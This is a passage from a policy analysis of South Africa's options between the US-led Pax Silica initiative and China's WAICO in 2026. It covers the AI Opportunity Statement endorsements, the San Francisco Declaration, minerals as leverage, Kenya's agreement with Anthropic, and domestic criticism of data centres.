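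Adams wants the government to set minimum terms for every foreign computing investment above R500 million. These could cover data protection and technology transfer, and operators of large computing facilities would have to report them. Microsoft's R5.4 billion plan is more than ten times the proposed threshold. Adams published the argument on 23 April 2026, three days before the government withdrew the draft AI policy he wanted to strengthen.

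The World Bank (2026) is much more doubtful about the bargaining power of countries that mine minerals without processing them. It has similar doubts about data, and Adams also counts South Africa's financial, health and farming data among the country's assets.

The World Bank's objection to extraction without processing applies more to manganese than to platinum, which South Africa already refines in large amounts. Platinum's main customers are carmakers, not the companies South Africa would most like to influence, such as the cloud provider Microsoft. A threat to withhold platinum would first hurt mines in South Africa and carmakers in countries such as Japan and Germany. It could influence Microsoft only if Washington or another government stepped in.

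Buyers could also reduce the damage. Recyclers recovered about 140,000 kilograms of platinum and palladium in 2025, equal to almost 40% of what mines produced. Carmakers can replace some platinum with palladium, which Russia also sells. Cobalt prices rose sharply when the DRC restricted exports, so a South African restriction might raise revenue for a while. But higher prices would encourage recycling and substitution.

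South Africa's minerals seem to have protected its mineral trade with the United States but little else. The United States depended on imports for 89% of its platinum in 2025, which probably helps to explain why its July tariffs exempted the metal. Four months later, it still removed South Africa's trade preferences.

South Africa's domestic market is probably a better tool for getting what Adams wants. A company that hopes to sell cloud services to South African hospitals and ministries has to follow South African rules, and the state can write conditions into its own contracts without restricting any exports. It could require suppliers to let customers move their data to a competitor, which would also make neutrality easier to maintain. If the government asked for too much, companies might serve the country from data centres abroad.

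Ruthenium could be the one metal that gives South Africa some direct influence over data centres. American imports of it rose by about 43% in 2025, to 14,000 kilograms. South Africa probably mines most of the world's supply, because ruthenium comes from the same ore as platinum. Miners cannot easily produce more ruthenium without also digging up more platinum, so a shortage could last. But if the government threatened to restrict supply, it would risk driving away electronics companies it might otherwise persuade to process the metal in South Africa.

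## September to December 2026: African endorsements and the San Francisco Declaration

In September 2026, Morocco and Mauritius became the first African governments known to have endorsed the AI Opportunity Statement, the American text that favours light regulation. They were among 19 governments that did so during the UN General Assembly's high-level week. The State Department announced the group on 1 October, and the total rose from 35 to 54, according to *Morocco Joins US-Led AI Opportunity Partnership Amid Washington-Beijing Tech Rivalry* (Faouzi, 2026). Eleven of the 19 are European. The others are Malaysia, Vietnam, Peru, the Dominican Republic, Palau, Tonga and the two African countries.

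Endorsing the statement does not make a government a signatory of the Pax Silica Declaration, and no African government is known to have signed it since August. *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group* (Starr, 2026) identifies El Salvador as the June signatory missing from earlier lists. Italy and Paraguay signed later, and Portugal appears on some recent lists, which would bring the total to 27.

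The State Department overstated the significance of the September endorsements. Its economic affairs account wrote that "19 more countries just aligned with the American tech stack", meaning American chips, software and models, and promised "more open markets" for American companies. But the version of the statement that the Japanese Foreign Ministry published in June does not mention alignment or contain any request to buy American products. Unless Washington changed the wording over the summer, a Moroccan ministry could endorse the statement and still buy its servers from Huawei.

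Neither African endorser took much of a risk. Morocco has had a free trade agreement with the United States since 2006 and signed a minerals memorandum with it in February. Mauritius has no known minerals deal with Washington, and neither country had joined WAICO. Kenya, Guinea, Rwanda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC) have all signed or discussed minerals agreements with the United States, but none was in the September group.

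### Endorsers that also joined China's organisation

At least five of the 54 endorsers have also signed the agreement to set up WAICO. Starr lists Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Serbia among the original founders, and Fudan University reports that Georgia and Vietnam joined later.

| Country | Signed the WAICO agreement | Endorsed the AI Opportunity Statement | Signed the Pax Silica Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
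| Kazakhstan | 16 July 2026 | 25 June 2026 | Yes |
| Malaysia | 16 July 2026 | September 2026 | No |
| Serbia | 16 July 2026 | September 2026 | No |
| Georgia | 31 July 2026 | September 2026 | No |
| Vietnam | 31 July 2026 | September 2026 | No |

The true number may be higher, because at least eight of the June endorsers remain unidentified and some of them could be African or belong to WAICO. The Dominican Republic is not part of the overlap, because the WAICO member is Dominica, a different Caribbean country.

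Kazakhstan endorsed the American statement three weeks before anyone could join WAICO, so Washington could not have objected to its membership then. The other four had already signed China's agreement when the State Department welcomed them, less than seven weeks after Reuters reported the draft letter's instruction that endorsers stay out of "duplicative initiatives".

American officials may have abandoned that demand, or decided to apply it only to signatories of the declaration, since the draft letter described signing the declaration as the real commitment. Or they may expect the four governments to put off ratifying the WAICO agreement. In any case, signing the WAICO agreement did not stop a government from endorsing the American statement, and the State Department publicly celebrated the endorsements.

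This fits what Indonesia's economic coordinating minister, Airlangga Hartarto, told reporters in July, that WAICO was "not necessarily at odds" with Pax Silica because the two had different priorities. Indonesia has not joined both, but Malaysia and Vietnam have now come close to doing so.

Malaysia's endorsement did not give it easier access to chips. On 19 November, the US Commerce Department added Malaysia to the countries that need an export licence for the most advanced chips, less than two months after the State Department had counted it as aligned.

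For South Africa, the Malaysian example is more useful than the Kazakh one. Pretoria could in principle endorse the American statement while remaining in WAICO, which would make it easier to call itself neutral than belonging to the Chinese organisation alone. The WAICO agreement would still carry more weight, because it is a treaty and the American statement is not. The statement's preference for light regulation might also cause some argument in South Africa, where MPs are considering an AI Act, although seven EU members endorsed the statement in September despite already having such a law. The larger difficulty is that Washington would have to want South Africa's endorsement, and it was still keeping Ramaphosa out of the G20.

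### The San Francisco Declaration

The AI Opportunity Statement extended the American network to governments that play little part in making AI. The United States also drew a much smaller group closer together when Jacob Helberg convened a "Founders Retreat" in San Francisco. Ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity there on 15 November: Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates (UAE), the United Kingdom and the United States.

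The ten signatories agreed to coordinate how they protect the technology and infrastructure behind advanced AI. They described economic security as a foundation of national security, according to Pajhwok Afghan News' *US, nine allies sign pact to secure AI supply chains* (2026), which relied on Reuters. Like the first declaration, this one does not name China, but Bureaucracy Times notes that it covers economic coercion, non-market practices and unauthorised transfers of technology, all common American complaints about Beijing.

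The San Francisco Declaration mainly adds stronger attention to protecting technology. The first declaration only recognised that cooperation on this was important. The new one is meant to strengthen efforts against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of technology, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). Such transfer or misuse could include a dealer shipping controlled chips through a third country, or an engineer taking a chip design to a foreign competitor.

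The ten want to protect chips, software, technical knowledge, energy infrastructure, communications networks, logistics and data management, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies* (2026). Israeli officials connect the declaration with "Collaborative Sovereignty", in which countries protect their technology together and rely less on suppliers outside the group. Erez Askal, the head of Israel's National AI Directorate, argued that no country can achieve technological sovereignty alone. The idea suits Israel, which has chip designers and cybersecurity companies to offer its partners. A country that only buys technology would still depend on foreign suppliers, even if they were allies.

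The declaration also gives Pax Silica its first regular machinery, in the form of five working groups:

- innovation policy
- the adoption of advanced AI
- supply-chain cooperation
- secure industrial hubs
- technology security and resilience

The group on innovation policy will probably cover much of the same ground as the AI Opportunity Statement. The technology security group could matter more to outsiders. If its members agreed on a list of sensitive products, or on how to check a buyer, companies in all ten countries might apply the same test to a customer in Johannesburg. Common rules would make it harder for a buyer turned away by a supplier in one country to try another country, as may be possible today.

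None of this has happened yet. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) reports that the declaration does not impose immediate trade restrictions. Bureaucracy Times adds that it leaves open how governments will carry out their commitments, what federal money is available and how Congress or the public could judge the results.

### An inner circle of ten

The ten signatories are the first ten governments that signed the Pax Silica Declaration: the seven from December 2025, followed by Qatar, the UAE and India. Sweden, the eleventh to sign it, was not included. Washington therefore seems to have chosen the ten by when they signed the declaration rather than by how much technology they had to protect. Otherwise the Netherlands, the only source of the most advanced chipmaking machines, would surely have been chosen ahead of Qatar.

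The group may grow. According to Pajhwok Afghan News, the Financial Times reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to join the following week. There is no public confirmation that they did. On 25 November a Chinese state newspaper still listed only the United States and nine partners, and accused them of building an "exclusive small circle" (Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026)). The newspaper is hardly impartial, but its description has some basis, since fewer than half of the Pax Silica signatories belong to the new group. The description would be much less apt if the Europeans joined.

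By the end of November, governments could be attached to the American initiative in three ways.

| Text | Governments | Known African governments | Known WAICO members |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Opportunity Statement | 54 | 2 | 5 |
| Pax Silica Declaration | 26 or 27 | 0 | 1 |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The numbers in the last column are too small to show a rule that gets stricter towards the centre, though Washington may see it that way. Kazakhstan is the only Pax Silica signatory in WAICO, so a group of ten signatories picked at random would more likely than not have left it out. All ten countries in the actual group had also signed the first declaration months before WAICO existed.

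The difference between the ten and the other signatories could still matter, because the working groups may set expectations for everyone. Kazakhstan, Chile, Argentina and Paraguay joined Pax Silica largely because of their minerals, and all four are outside the new group. Australia is the only one of the ten that Helberg valued mainly as a source of minerals. An African mining country that signed the Pax Silica Declaration now would probably start in Chile's position, with little influence over rules that richer partners were already discussing.

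The Philippines has perhaps the most reason to mind its exclusion. One working group will deal with secure industrial hubs, and the Philippine government is planning such a hub at New Clark City. In May, Joshua Bingcang, the head of the state agency developing the site, said the United States had asked for the hub to operate under American law and for its personnel to have diplomatic immunity, and that his government had refused. Helberg denied seeking immunity and said the United States wanted legal certainty for investors. If the ten now agree on a standard model for hubs, the Philippines could face similar requests, this time with the support of nine other governments.

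But belonging to the inner group does not guarantee special treatment. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and four days later the United States added it to the countries that need a licence for advanced chips. Officials must have been preparing that rule for some time, so Singapore evidently did not secure an exemption as a condition of signing. The ten now have a better chance to shape common rules, but there is no sign yet that they have gained easier access to American hardware.

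### Kenya's deal with Anthropic and other routes

African governments could work with American AI companies without going through the State Department. In September, Kenya signed a joint declaration with Anthropic that creates a framework for cooperation on responsible AI, research and practical applications (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). Anthropic had named Kenya in a threat report only days earlier.

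By then Kenya was a founding member of WAICO, was a partner of Anthropic and was negotiating a minerals deal with Washington. This is close to what South African officials mean by judging each arrangement on its merits, and Kenya did it without much dispute with either power. Its far better relations with Washington give it an advantage over South Africa.

An agreement with a company can be quicker to reach than one with a government, and it can cover practical matters such as research and training. But Anthropic has to obey American law, so a cooperation framework would not have protected Kenyan users from the June order that cut foreigners off from the company's newest models, and it could not protect them from another such order.

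Some African governments also supported a proposal that neither superpower had backed. On the eve of the General Assembly's high-level week, 21 countries called for stronger international oversight of the most powerful AI systems, according to The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026). The Netherlands took part three months after signing the Pax Silica Declaration, which suggests that it does not regard signing as a promise to avoid regulation. The absence of the United States and China is a serious weakness because their companies build nearly all of the systems that the 21 countries want overseen.

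Not all developing countries are eager for such oversight. Many used their General Assembly speeches to ask for a larger role in writing the rules and more access to AI, according to *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026). Pakistan, a WAICO member, supported slowing the development of the most advanced AI but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". An African government could raise the same objection to the San Francisco Declaration, because it makes little difference to a buyer whether a supplier refuses to sell for safety or national security reasons.

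China offers another route. Starr reports that China has promised 5,000 training opportunities over five years and plans centres for applying AI in Africa and other regions. It also wants to give more countries access to Mazu, a weather platform that uses AI to provide early warnings. Mazu could be valuable to a country such as Mozambique, which often suffers cyclones. The training offer amounts to only 1,000 places a year, or about 28 for each of WAICO's other 36 founding members if China reserved them all for those countries.

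### Ramaphosa in Silicon Valley and his critics at home

Ramaphosa also took South Africa's case to American companies, leading his 300-member delegation to Silicon Valley in mid-November, within days of the signing in nearby San Francisco. There is no public record of a meeting with Helberg or any discussion of Pax Silica during the trip.

The companies that earn money in South Africa have a reason to argue against restrictions on the country, so they could become useful allies for a president whom Washington was shutting out of its meetings. But they cannot prevent restrictions, and the new working groups could eventually recommend some.

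Some South Africans did not welcome these overtures. On 16 and 17 November, labour and community groups met at the Women's Jail, a former prison on Constitution Hill in Johannesburg, to discuss who would bear the burdens of AI in South Africa. They called the event an alternative AI indaba, using a Southern African word for a meeting on important matters. At the Cape Town venue of the Africa Tech Festival, protesters also demonstrated against data centres.

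Participants then compiled questions for Ramaphosa in an open letter, Daily Maverick's *Dear Mr President, the alternative AI Indaba wants a word* (2026). They wanted him to answer some himself and put others to the technology companies. Their concerns were decent work, the distribution of natural resources, and access to water and electricity. They also reminded him that organised labour had joined his delegation to the United States in May 2025, when Zingiswa Losi, president of the trade union federation Cosatu, spoke in the Oval Office. This implies that workers had less of a voice this time.

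It is hard to know how many South Africans share the letter's views, but its questions expose a gap in the government's case for neutrality. Malatsi's argument is about which foreign suppliers South Africa should work with, while the groups in Johannesburg were asking what effects hosting the technology at all would have. A 20-megawatt data centre draws the same power whether its chips come from Nvidia or Huawei. If the government intends to judge each arrangement on its merits, it will have to decide how much weight to give water, electricity and jobs as well as price and politics. It could do so in the national AI policy or in Ramaphosa's action plan.

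The government's position on the two rival groups did not visibly change. Neither Ramaphosa nor Malatsi is known to have made a new statement on Pax Silica or WAICO between September and early December, and South Africa is not reported to have ratified the WAICO agreement.
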